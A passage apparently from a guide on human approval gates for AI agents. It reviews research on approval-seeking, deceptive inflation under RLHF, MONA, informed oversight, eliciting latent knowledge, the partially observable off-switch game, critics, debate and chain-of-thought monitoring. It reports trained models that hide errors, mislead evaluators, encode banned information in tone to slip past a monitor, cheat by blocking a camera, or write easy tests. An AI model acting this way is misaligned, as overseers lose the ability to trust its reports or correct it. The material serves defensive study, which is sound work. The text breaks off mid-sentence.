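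A method that the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in the 1970s for finding bugs shows how much it matters whether seeds are as hard to spot as real bad proposals. Suppose operators refuse 24 of 30 seeds, and in the same period they refuse eight real proposals that turn out to have been bad. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, the operators caught 80 percent of both, so there were about ten real bad proposals and they approved two. If a later audit instead finds that they approved eight, they caught only half of the real bad proposals, and the seeds were too easy.

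The audit has the same weakness if the auditors rely on what the agent reported. Some proposals look good to the operator, the testers and the auditors because the only evidence against them is in the agent's own data. Nobody can turn such a case into a seed until someone has examined that data.

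## Check whether the agent has been shaped to win approval

A seeded test measures how often operators approve bad proposals from the current agent. If the agent learns from their answers, its later proposals may become harder to refuse without becoming better. This is approval-seeking, which means choosing actions or messages because they win approval, whatever their merit. A design or training process that reinforces whatever was approved before is enough to cause it, even if the agent has no intent to deceive.

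### A robot that counts interruptions

One robotics project used a learning rule simple enough to work through by hand. The rule changed how a robot carried out its commands, but not the robot's goals. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, wanted a robot to estimate how much its operator trusted it. (Most computational measures of trust run the other way and estimate how far an agent should trust others, hence "inverse".) The robot can't observe the operator's opinion and may have no time to ask, so it counts interruptions:

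trust = Σ *wᵢ* × *cᵢ*.

Here *cᵢ* is +1 if the operator let the robot finish command *i* and −1 if they interrupted it. The weight *wᵢ*, between 0 and 1, lets a serious interruption count for more than a trivial one. When the score reaches +5, the robot keeps its current behaviour. When it falls to −5, the robot changes its behaviour and starts a new score.

Floyd and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive between two points in a town. It could vary its speed from 0.5 to 10 metres per second and its distance from obstacles from 0.1 to 2 metres. Each of three simulated operators supervised 500 trials:

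| Operator | Interrupts if a run takes over 15 seconds | Interrupts after a collision | Speeds the robot settled on | Distances it settled on | Behaviours tried, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 95% | 5% | 3.5–10 m/s | 0.1–1.9 m | 20.3 |
| Safety-focused | 5% | 95% | 0.5–10 m/s | 0.4–1.9 m | 2.8 |
| Balanced | 95% | 95% | 3.5–10 m/s | 0.4–1.9 m | 27.0 |

The robot adapted to each operator largely as hoped. Such adaptation is a legitimate aim, since some operators are in a hurry and others aren't, and people may leave a useful robot idle if they dislike how it drives.

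*Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, a companion paper from the same year, describes a version that also stores its earlier searches. It tried fewer than two behaviours on average with every operator, because it could match a new operator's interruptions to those in its stored searches. An agent can therefore learn during use, without retraining, what a particular operator will accept.

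The speed-focused operator let most collisions pass because speed mattered more. But the score would look the same if an operator cared about collisions and missed them. As a thought experiment, suppose the robot collides on every run, and its operator would always interrupt after a collision but notices only 5 percent of them. If every command has a weight of 1, the score changes on average by

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 per run.

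The score reaches +5 in about six runs, and the robot keeps the behaviour. The chance that it reaches −5 first is about one in 2.5 million.

Now suppose a safer setting avoids every collision but makes the robot late, and the operator interrupts 95 percent of late runs. The score falls by 0.9 a run, and the robot abandons the safer setting after about six runs. It keeps the dangerous fault, colliding, and drops the minor one, being late, because the operator sees only the lateness. The operator would have to notice more than half of the collisions for the robot to be more likely to drop the dangerous behaviour than to keep it.

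Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the operator trusts the robot too little and doesn't handle an operator who trusts it too much. They suggest that the robot could occasionally misbehave on purpose and tell the operator if they fail to interrupt. This resembles a seeded bad proposal, but at an approval gate the organisation should run such tests and keep the results from the agent, because an agent that learned from them would find out which faults its operator misses.

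In 2018 Aha's group suggested extending the idea by making the operator's trust one of an agent's motives when it selects goals. One of the group's agents already scored each possible goal on three motives: serving its operators' goals, conserving resources and exploring. It multiplied how well a goal would serve each motive by that motive's urgency, added the results, and pursued the goal with the highest total. The group had not yet built the trust motive into a goal-reasoning agent.

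Suppose the underwater vehicle's other motives give 0.6 to investigating a vessel and 0.4 to retreating, and that the operator's past answers give retreating 0.9 for trust and investigating 0.5. If the trust motive has urgency *u*, retreating wins when

0.4 + 0.9*u* > 0.6 + 0.5*u*, so *u* > 0.5.

The new motive improves the choice if the operator prefers retreats because the vehicle would be hard to replace, but makes it worse if they refuse investigations only because those proposals are long and confusing. The log of approved retreats would look the same either way.

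### Approval after reflection

Some alignment researchers have proposed deliberately basing an agent's choices on approval. In 2014 Paul Christiano described an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano mainly argues that this design should fail more gently than one with a fixed goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the error and resist correction. If an approval-directed agent's overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will just act carelessly, and somebody will probably notice. The agent will also accept changes to its own design if the overseer would approve of them. But it won't take good actions whose merit the overseer can't see even on reflection.

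An agent trained on the approvals people actually give has a different target from an approval-directed agent. Suppose the operator approves a retreat 95 percent of the time after reading "Hostile vessel detected. Retreat?" and 75 percent of the time after reading a message with the odds and the drawbacks. Training on those answers favours the short message. An approval-directed agent would estimate how the operator would rate *sending* each message after an hour's thought, and most operators would presumably prefer the more informative one.

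Nobody has a record of what operators would say after reflection, so the agent has to estimate it from the ratings it has. Christiano notes that an overseer may rate an action highly because they don't understand it, and that an agent looking for high ratings might find such actions. He suggests making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that it wouldn't search for the overseer's errors unless the overseer approved of the search. This design is untested. With less work, a developer could narrow the gap between ratings and reflective judgment by having operators spend an hour on a random sample of proposals and training only on those answers, although an hour's thought won't reveal a fact that only the agent has.

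A plain yes or no also doesn't show how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If a collapse were rated −1,000 instead, the expected rating would be about −9. An agent trained on a gate's yes-or-no answers could likewise learn to propose goals that are usually fine and occasionally disastrous.

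### Setting up a later approval

Developers train many current agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training strengthens choices that lead to high scores, or rewards. A choice normally gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. This teaches the agent to plan, but it can also teach it to act early in ways that make a later approval more likely.

Suppose the vehicle gets a reward of 1 for each approval and makes two proposals per mission. Its first proposal can be either an ordinary change of route, which the operator approves 80 percent of the time, or a request to switch off its routine traffic reports to save power, which the operator approves 70 percent of the time. Without the reports, the operator has less to check the second proposal against, and approves it 90 percent of the time instead of 50.

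| The vehicle's first proposal | Approval now | Approval later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the route | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Switch off the reports | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours switching off the reports. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic because each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward, so the vehicle would compare 0.8 with 0.7 and propose the change of route. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In state *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

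*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give that approval without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrote invented loan applications to remove each applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone and then used the tone to decide, which the monitor rarely penalised. With MONA and the same rewards, the model made about the best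 decisions possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect them.

In another experiment, a model wrote its own tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. If a gate lets the agent define success for its new goal, the agent may similarly choose criteria that are too easy to meet.

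The third test used a small grid on which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and perfect approvals, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approvals with ones from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed longer. The result is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely do the task has probably not learned to cheat either.

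MONA's main limitation for goal-change proposals is that it covers only schemes that take several steps. Writing a persuasive message takes one step, and Farquhar and colleagues show that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think its action will turn out well. They add that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make this problem worse, and a goal-change proposal usually includes such an explanation.

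Basing approval on results also brings the original problem back. When approval in the loan test depended on the decisions of a separate, fixed model, the agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries. An organisation that compares each proposal's forecast with the outcome should therefore be cautious about using the comparison as a training reward. It can use the records to decide how far to trust the agent without training the agent on them.

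MONA has a drawback too, because an agent trained this way won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happens

The reports in the vehicle's first proposal mattered because the operator couldn't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an agent learns through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the people judging its behaviour can't see everything. In RLHF, people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, developers train a model to predict which examples people prefer, and the agent learns to behave in ways that the model scores highly.

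In their example, an agent installs software for a user who sees only a log. A failed installation costs the user 5 points. The agent can run the installation in a way that hides error messages, and a hidden failure costs the user a further penalty *r*. A user who finds no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program. If *p* is the probability they give to a hidden failure, the empty log looks like a loss of *p*(5 + *r*). Hiding the failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

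*p*(5 + *r*) < 5, so *p* < 5/(5 + *r*).

Suppose a hidden failure is a loss of 6 and a visible failure is a loss of 5. If the user thinks a hidden failure is 50 percent likely, it looks like a loss of only 3. Training teaches the agent to hide errors unless the user thinks a hidden failure is more than 83 percent likely.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Let *G* be the true value of what the agent did and *G*ₒ the value the evaluator estimates from what they saw. The evaluator overestimates by max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*). An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best possible behaviour, its behaviour produces a larger average overestimate and looks better to the evaluator.

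The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent's behaviour reduces the operator's average underestimate of its value but is worth less than the best behaviour. Suppose that an immediate retreat is worth 10 to the vehicle's operator, who has little evidence for it and estimates its value at 7. If the vehicle first spends ten minutes recording more pings, the retreat is worth only 8, but the operator estimates its value correctly. Training on the operator's estimates therefore favours the delay, even though an immediate retreat is worth more to the operator.

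Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favours a behaviour that isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to the evaluator, the agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends in a fixed way on what happened.

The analysis also shows that the advice to assume the worst about anything a proposal leaves out can backfire. In a version of the installation example where success is unlikely, the agent should stop before trying. But a very suspicious user would read the resulting silence as a hidden failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway and display the error. Scepticism works much better when the agent can easily prove its case.

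The proof describes a perfectly trained agent, and the experiments used simulated evaluators, so neither shows how often the problem occurs in practice. The model also leaves out agents that tell people directly what happened. An agent that writes its own proposals has more influence over the operator's view than the model allows, which probably makes both problems easier to produce.

### An experiment with human evaluators

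Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They used RLHF or a close imitation of it to train two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the work came from before or after the training.

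| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more accurate than before. The last two columns are miss rates, so they limit how strongly an approval could indicate that the work was correct. Even if the students had approved every correct program, the likelihood ratio would have fallen from 3.4 to 2.1. If 30 percent of programs were correct, the chance that an approved program was correct would have fallen from 59 percent to 47 percent.

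The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests the students thought to run. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazy.

These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They say that their evidence is not comprehensive, and they distinguish the paid annotators' feedback used in standard RLHF from feedback by ordinary users. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that standard training raises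 people's miss rates. Its method is still a reasonable way to find out, because it compared miss rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

### When honesty costs the agent an approval

The risk at an approval gate depends on where the agent's rewards come from. If the developer bases rewards on the operator's answers, the agent may learn to win the operator's next approval at the expense of the operator's interests. If the rewards come from somewhere else, the agent may instead propose goals that would earn those rewards and treat the operator as an obstacle.

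When the operator's answers are the agent's reward, the agent can be penalised for disclosing drawbacks, even if no one intends this. Suppose the vehicle knows that a retreat will pass through a strong current. The operator refuses 40 percent of the time when the vehicle mentions the current and 10 percent when it doesn't. Training on those refusals could teach the vehicle to avoid the current or to stop mentioning it, and leaving out a sentence is usually easier than finding another route. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar risk with software monitors: an agent trained against a scanner for malicious code might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. So if an agent starts reporting fewer drawbacks, that is not evidence that its proposals have improved.

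### What to ask, and what to test

Anyone relying on a gate should ask the developer how the agent learned:

- Did the operators' answers, or a model that predicts them, count as a reward?
- Could a proposal earn credit for the approval of a later one?
- Did the people who gave approvals see what the agent had done, or only what it told them?
- Did the agent lose reward when it disclosed a drawback and the operator refused?
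- Does the agent remember past answers, and can it use them when it writes a proposal?

A yes to the last question matters even if the developer never trains on approvals, as the example of the robot that remembered its earlier searches showed.

The developer may not know all the answers, particularly if they built the agent on another company's model. In that case, the organisation can compare two versions of the agent, from before and after an update or a period of learning. It has both versions write proposals using the same data, taken from situations in which changing the goal would be a mistake, and shows each set of proposals to different operators.

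Suppose operators approve 40 of 200 bad proposals from the earlier version and 60 of 200 from the later one. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 or 3 percent of the time. If operators approve 90 percent of good proposals from either version, the likelihood ratio has fallen from 4.5 to 3. If 30 percent of proposals are good, the chance that an approved one is good has fallen from 66 to 56 percent. The overall approval rate would have risen, which a company could easily mistake for an improvement.

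The simplest precaution is to keep the operator's approvals and refusals out of the agent's training and memory. The agent will then keep making proposals that the operator always refuses, and won't learn how much risk the operator will accept. If an organisation wants the agent to learn those preferences, it can let the agent use operators' reasons for refusing, once someone has checked them against the facts. The organisation can then repeat the comparison after each update.

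## Give the operator what the agent knows

Keeping the operator's answers out of the agent's training removes one reason for the agent to hide a drawback. But the operator still won't learn of drawbacks that only the agent has noticed. If the operator knew everything relevant that the agent knew, the agent's framing would matter much less, and an approval would be better evidence about the goal itself.

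### The overseer who can't spot a copy

In 2016 Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem. An overseer who trains an agent by scoring its actions can reliably reward good actions only if the overseer knows everything the agent knows that is relevant to judging them.

Christiano gives the example of an agent trained to produce original art. The agent might copy an obscure painting, and an overseer who has never seen that painting will judge the copy on its looks and give it a high score.

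Suppose the agent's own work looks worth 7 points and the copy looks worth 9, but the overseer would give a known copy nothing. If the overseer never spots copies, training favours copying. If they spot a share *d* of them, copying earns 9(1 − *d*) on average, so original work pays better only when

9(1 − *d*) < 7, so *d* > 22 percent.

Suspecting every painting equally doesn't help. An overseer who thinks a fifth of all paintings are copies, and marks every painting down by a fifth, gives the original 5.6 and the copy 7.2, so the copy still scores higher.

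If the agent looks up pictures in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones it looked at. The overseer can't do this if the agent has memorised the painting in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

*Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that a more capable overseer might not solve this, because the agent may still have thought of something the overseer hasn't. Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. An overseer who is better at Sudoku can find other solutions, but most won't match the agent's part, so the overseer can't tell whether that part can be completed.

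In another of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The overseer can't detect the messages, so they have to give every picture the same score.

A comment below the entry points out that the Sudoku agent can prove its answer is good by showing the full solution, and an overseer can easily reward it for doing so. There is no such short proof that the cat picture is clean. If the picture contains a hidden message, there is a short proof of that, but an agent that hid the message has no reason to offer it. Goal-change proposals usually involve both kinds of fact. The underwater vehicle can show its operator a recording of the pings, but it can't show that it has no evidence of a trawler.

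### Refusing whatever you don't understand

An operator could refuse every proposal they can't follow. Christiano illustrates the drawback with an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can understand. The engineers can build the accelerator and see whether it works, or they can refuse and permanently give up every good design of that kind.

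The rule is also hard to apply. An operator understands some consequences of any action but not others, so there is no separate group of proposals that they fully understand. An operator who approves a retreat may know exactly where the vehicle is going but nothing about the current on the way.

Judging by results is no safer when the agent can influence how those results look. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and its overseer rewards it whenever a detector reports no attack. The agent may try something that happens to stop the detector from picking up attacks. The overseer then rewards the agent, and the agent repeats the action more often.

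In 2016, Christiano listed the problem among several difficulties in designing rewards, and he thought there might be some inherent limits on what people can delegate. Some readers didn't see why the example of original art mattered, and his 2019 revision used others, such as defending a computer system. It also set a stricter requirement. The overseer has to know every particular thing the agent knows, not just be more capable in general.

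His *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define such an overseer, as a system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The reason for wanting one is fairly simple. Let *U*(*a*) be the true value of an action *a*, and let the overseer's reward be

*r*(*a*) = E[*U*(*a*)],

the value the overseer expects, given what they know. An agent that maximises reward picks *a*₁ over *a*₂ when the overseer expects more from *a*₁. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, nothing in the agent's possession could show that this was the wrong choice. The argument says nothing about how to build such an overseer.

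The operator still doesn't need to understand everything the agent does. Christiano's example is linear regression, a method for fitting a line to data, which finds a better line than most people could draw but probably holds no information that they lack. Similarly, the operator at an approval gate doesn't need to follow the vehicle's path-planning, but does need any fact the vehicle has that would change their decision.

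Part of the problem is easy for a symbolic agent like Aha's vehicle, because its beliefs are explicit statements that a gate can read directly. Many newer agents run on neural networks, which store information in a form that people can't read.

### Two reporters with the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to learn what an agent knows even by asking it. Its example is a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The video would look equally good if someone had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. But to predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen. This knowledge is latent, meaning that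 it affects the predictions but doesn't appear in them.

A developer could add a reporter, a part of the system that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developer would train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope it stays honest on hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart. The direct translator converts what the system knows into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that. Suppose an underwater vehicle learns its own model of the sea, and its designers train a reporter to answer "Is the vessel hostile?":

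| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a hostile patrol boat in plain view | Hostile | Hostile |
| Training: a ferry in plain view | Harmless | Harmless |
| At the gate: an unseen trawler whose pings sound like the patrol boat's | Harmless, if the vehicle has worked this out | Hostile |

Both reporters score perfectly in training if the training labels are correct. If the labellers made mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. At the approval gate, the human simulator repeats the operator's own guess as if it were independent confirmation.

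Researchers have looked for training methods that would rule out the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the system's internal state. But a dishonest reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state to pick at random among situations that would look the same to a person, which would make its answers vary.

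These arguments concern what could go wrong in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce, and they think the direct translator may even be more natural. An organisation that buys an agent with a built-in "explain yourself" function should therefore ask how it behaves when the operator's evidence is misleading, since good answers in cases the operator can already judge prove very little about that.

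### When asking is worse than acting

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the off-switch game to study whether an agent entirely on the operator's side should always ask before acting. In the game, an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The assistant and the person share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. If the person is rational, the assistant can never do better than to wait.

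In that game the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, published by AAAI in 2025, let each of them see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes a program that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the program is worth 0. Running it is worth:

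| | Old-style program | New-style program |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for approval without saying which program it has written. On version 1.0, approving yields (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, approving yields (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the person approves. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

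The pair can do better if the assistant runs old-style programs without asking and asks only about new-style ones. The person, who knows this arrangement, refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which Garber and colleagues prove is the highest possible without a message. So an assistant can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person even when it wants exactly what that person wants.

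If the assistant tells the person which program it has written, the person approves only the two good combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

| What the assistant does | Average payoff | Good runs approved | Bad runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks and gives no details | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Runs old-style programs, asks about new-style ones | 1.75 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
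| Always asks and says which program it is | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The first row is the most worrying. The person does some good by avoiding the crash, since running everything would be worth only 0.5 on average. But they approve half of the good runs and half of the bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an approval is no evidence that a particular run is good. The person reasoned perfectly with the information they had, and one word from the assistant would have made their approval conclusive.

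More generally, Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can always wait for a rational person who already knows everything it knows, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. The same is true if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. If the person can instead tell the assistant everything they have observed, the assistant never needs to wait, but this gives the agent the decision, so it suits an approval gate only if the operator already trusts the agent's aims.

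### A slightly better message

When the assistant and the operator can communicate only partially, extra information or a larger choice of messages can never lower the best payoff they can reach together, but either one can make the assistant ask less often.

Garber and colleagues give a version of the example with three equally likely operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of program. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the assistant always to ask, and the average payoff is 1. When the person sees the whole number, always asking would raise the average payoff to about 1.17, but it is better for the assistant to run one kind of program without asking and ask only about the other, which raises it to 1.33. Seeing the whole number helps the person judge every request better, and it also gives the assistant a reason to ask less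 often.

The same can happen when the assistant gets more ways to describe what it has seen. In these examples, the person can work out what the assistant observed from the fact that it asked. New information can change which requests are worth using as signals.

The designer of a gate therefore has to make it compulsory rather than rely on the agent's goodwill to ask, and shouldn't assume that a slightly better form will help. The message should let the operator tell apart the cases that call for different answers, and a long message can fail at that as easily as a short one. In the file example, ten pages on the program's speed, author and history would be useless if they left out which version the program was for.

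The game leaves out the drawbacks of a compulsory gate because it assumes that asking has none. It also assumes a single decision, a rational person and identical interests, and Garber and colleagues don't know how often their examples have real counterparts. The assumption of identical interests matters most here, because an assistant with the same payoff as the person has no reason to lie about the program, but an agent that wants approval might.

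The person may also fail to use what they learn. Garber and colleagues show that giving more information to someone who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked can make the result worse. An assistant that shares this person's interests could then have a reason to keep them less informed. With a real operator, "full communication" has to mean giving them facts they can absorb in the time available.

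### What each remedy takes from the agent

Several methods try to get the missing facts to the operator without relying on the agent's own proposal. Each takes a different framing choice away from the agent:

| Remedy | What the agent no longer chooses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Which measurements the operator sees | Facts that only the agent can sense |
| A second planner | Which options and forecasts the operator sees | Errors in any data the two planners share |
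| A critic | Which drawbacks go unmentioned | Facts the critic can't reach, and the operator's judgement of what matters |
| Debate | Whether its argument goes unanswered | The question under debate, and facts that neither side has |
| Reading its written reasoning | Which recorded thoughts stay private | Whatever it works out without writing down |
| Translating its internal activity | Whether to mention something it has represented | Mistakes in the translation |

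An operator can't learn a fact from the agent's reasoning or internal activity if the agent never worked it out. The operator can sometimes learn it from sensors, planners and critics that are independent of the agent.

### Sensors and a second planner

A support ship could carry its own underwater microphone and run its own planning program. This needs no progress in AI research and works even if the agent is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues agree that setting up many independent sensors is good. They aren't satisfied with relying on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once, and they would rather not have to keep adding sensors to guard against the system.

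Even without an adversary, independence is easy to overestimate. Suppose two detectors each misclassify 10 percent of vessels. Both would be wrong 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but about 5 percent of the time if half of each detector's errors came from a shared cause, such as a layer of warm water that distorts sound.

A second planner that starts from the agent's readings has the same weakness. It does keep the agent from controlling the list of options, and it can propose a closer look at the vessel when the agent has offered only a retreat. But it may reject a good proposal because it lacks what the agent heard. When the two planners disagree, the gate should show the operator which input accounts for the difference.

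### A critic with a reason to object

A critic is a person or a separate AI system whose job is to find what a proposal leaves out. The critic should be separate from the agent because an agent rewarded for useful disclosures could start choosing goals that gave it plenty to disclose. The comment on Arbital's entry raises this problem.

The critic's own reward needs some care too. Suppose it earns 1 for each objection that a later check confirms and loses *f* for each one that turns out to be wrong. If it thinks an objection has probability *q* of being right, raising it pays when

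*q* > *f*/(1 + *f*).

With *f* at 1, the critic objects only when it is more than 50 percent sure. Setting *f* to 0.25 lowers that threshold to 20 percent, which suits irreversible decisions but gives the operator more false alarms to read. If the operator decided which objections counted, without any later check, the critic, like the agent, would have a reason to seek the operator's approval.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also found signs that large models had relevant knowledge that they couldn't or didn't put into their critiques. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that gap today is uncertain. People can also check a summary against its source text, while an operator often has nothing similar for checking an agent's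 proposal.

A critic that reads only the proposal is in the same position as the overseer who looks only at the cat picture. The critic needs the agent's sensor data and logs, or at least the right to ask for them.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Ideally, if one side leaves out something important, the other knows about it and has an incentive to bring it up. The judge would have to read only the few points that determine the decision, not everything the systems know. For the vehicle, one side would argue for retreating and the other for continuing the survey.

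Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking judges questions about stories they couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters, who had the story, could support their claims with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help. If they were equally accurate whichever answer was right, debate raised the likelihood ratio of their choice from 1.5 to about 7.

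That is a large improvement, and the setting resembles an approval gate because the judge lacked the evidence. But it was unusually favourable to debate, because one of the two answers was always correct and the debaters could quote the text that settled the question. The vehicle's operator may have to choose between a retreat and a survey when an option nobody has proposed would be better than either. Two copies of the same agent will also have the same gaps in their knowledge. If training has biased both towards getting the retreat approved, the one assigned to oppose it may not make the strongest case it can.

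### Reading the agent's thoughts

Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator, or more practically a monitoring program, can check this reasoning for drawbacks that the agent considered but left out of its proposal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by a large group of AI researchers, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. The paper acknowledges that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and warns that developers' choices could make the method stop working.

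There are signs that models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

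Researchers can also examine the activity inside the model's neural network, an approach called interpretability. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a tool that reads out concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. It improves on an earlier lens by giving less weight to noisy data and filtering out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate ideas the model was using, though they ask readers to treat the work like early results at a lab meeting.

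Suppose such a tool found "fishing net" inside a vehicle's neural network as the vehicle wrote "Hostile vessel detected". The operator would have a good reason to ask about trawlers. But the finding wouldn't show that the vehicle believed the vessel was a trawler, because the vehicle might have considered the idea and rejected it on good grounds.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind in 2025, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

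Such a tool can be useful but not sufficient, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one proposal in 20 conceals a rival explanation, and the tool flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, it flags 40 that conceal something and 95 that don't, so only about 30 percent of its warnings are correct. It also misses ten that conceal something. If an operator refused every flagged proposal, most of the refused proposals would conceal nothing. But an operator who used the flags to decide where to look harder would have 135 proposals to examine instead of 1,000.

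A translation tool can fail in the same way as a reporter. If its developers train it to produce text that people find plausible, it may learn to write what people expect the model to be thinking.

### Plant a fact that only the agent can sense

An organisation can test any of these remedies on its own agent. In a simulator, the testers give the vehicle evidence that the operator doesn't have and that makes retreat the wrong choice, such as the sound of a winch hauling in nets. They then run the same case without the sound. If the vehicle's estimates and internal activity are the same in both runs, the vehicle probably never registered the sound, and only a separate sensor could have helped. If they differ, the vehicle had the information, and the testers can see whether the remedy gets it to the operator.

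Suppose operators approve 40 percent of bad proposals and 90 percent of good ones without a critic. The critic then raises the planted fact in 60 percent of the bad cases, and operators approve only 10 percent of those. It also raises a false alarm about 10 percent of the good proposals, and operators approve half of those. If they judge the remaining proposals as before, the new rates are

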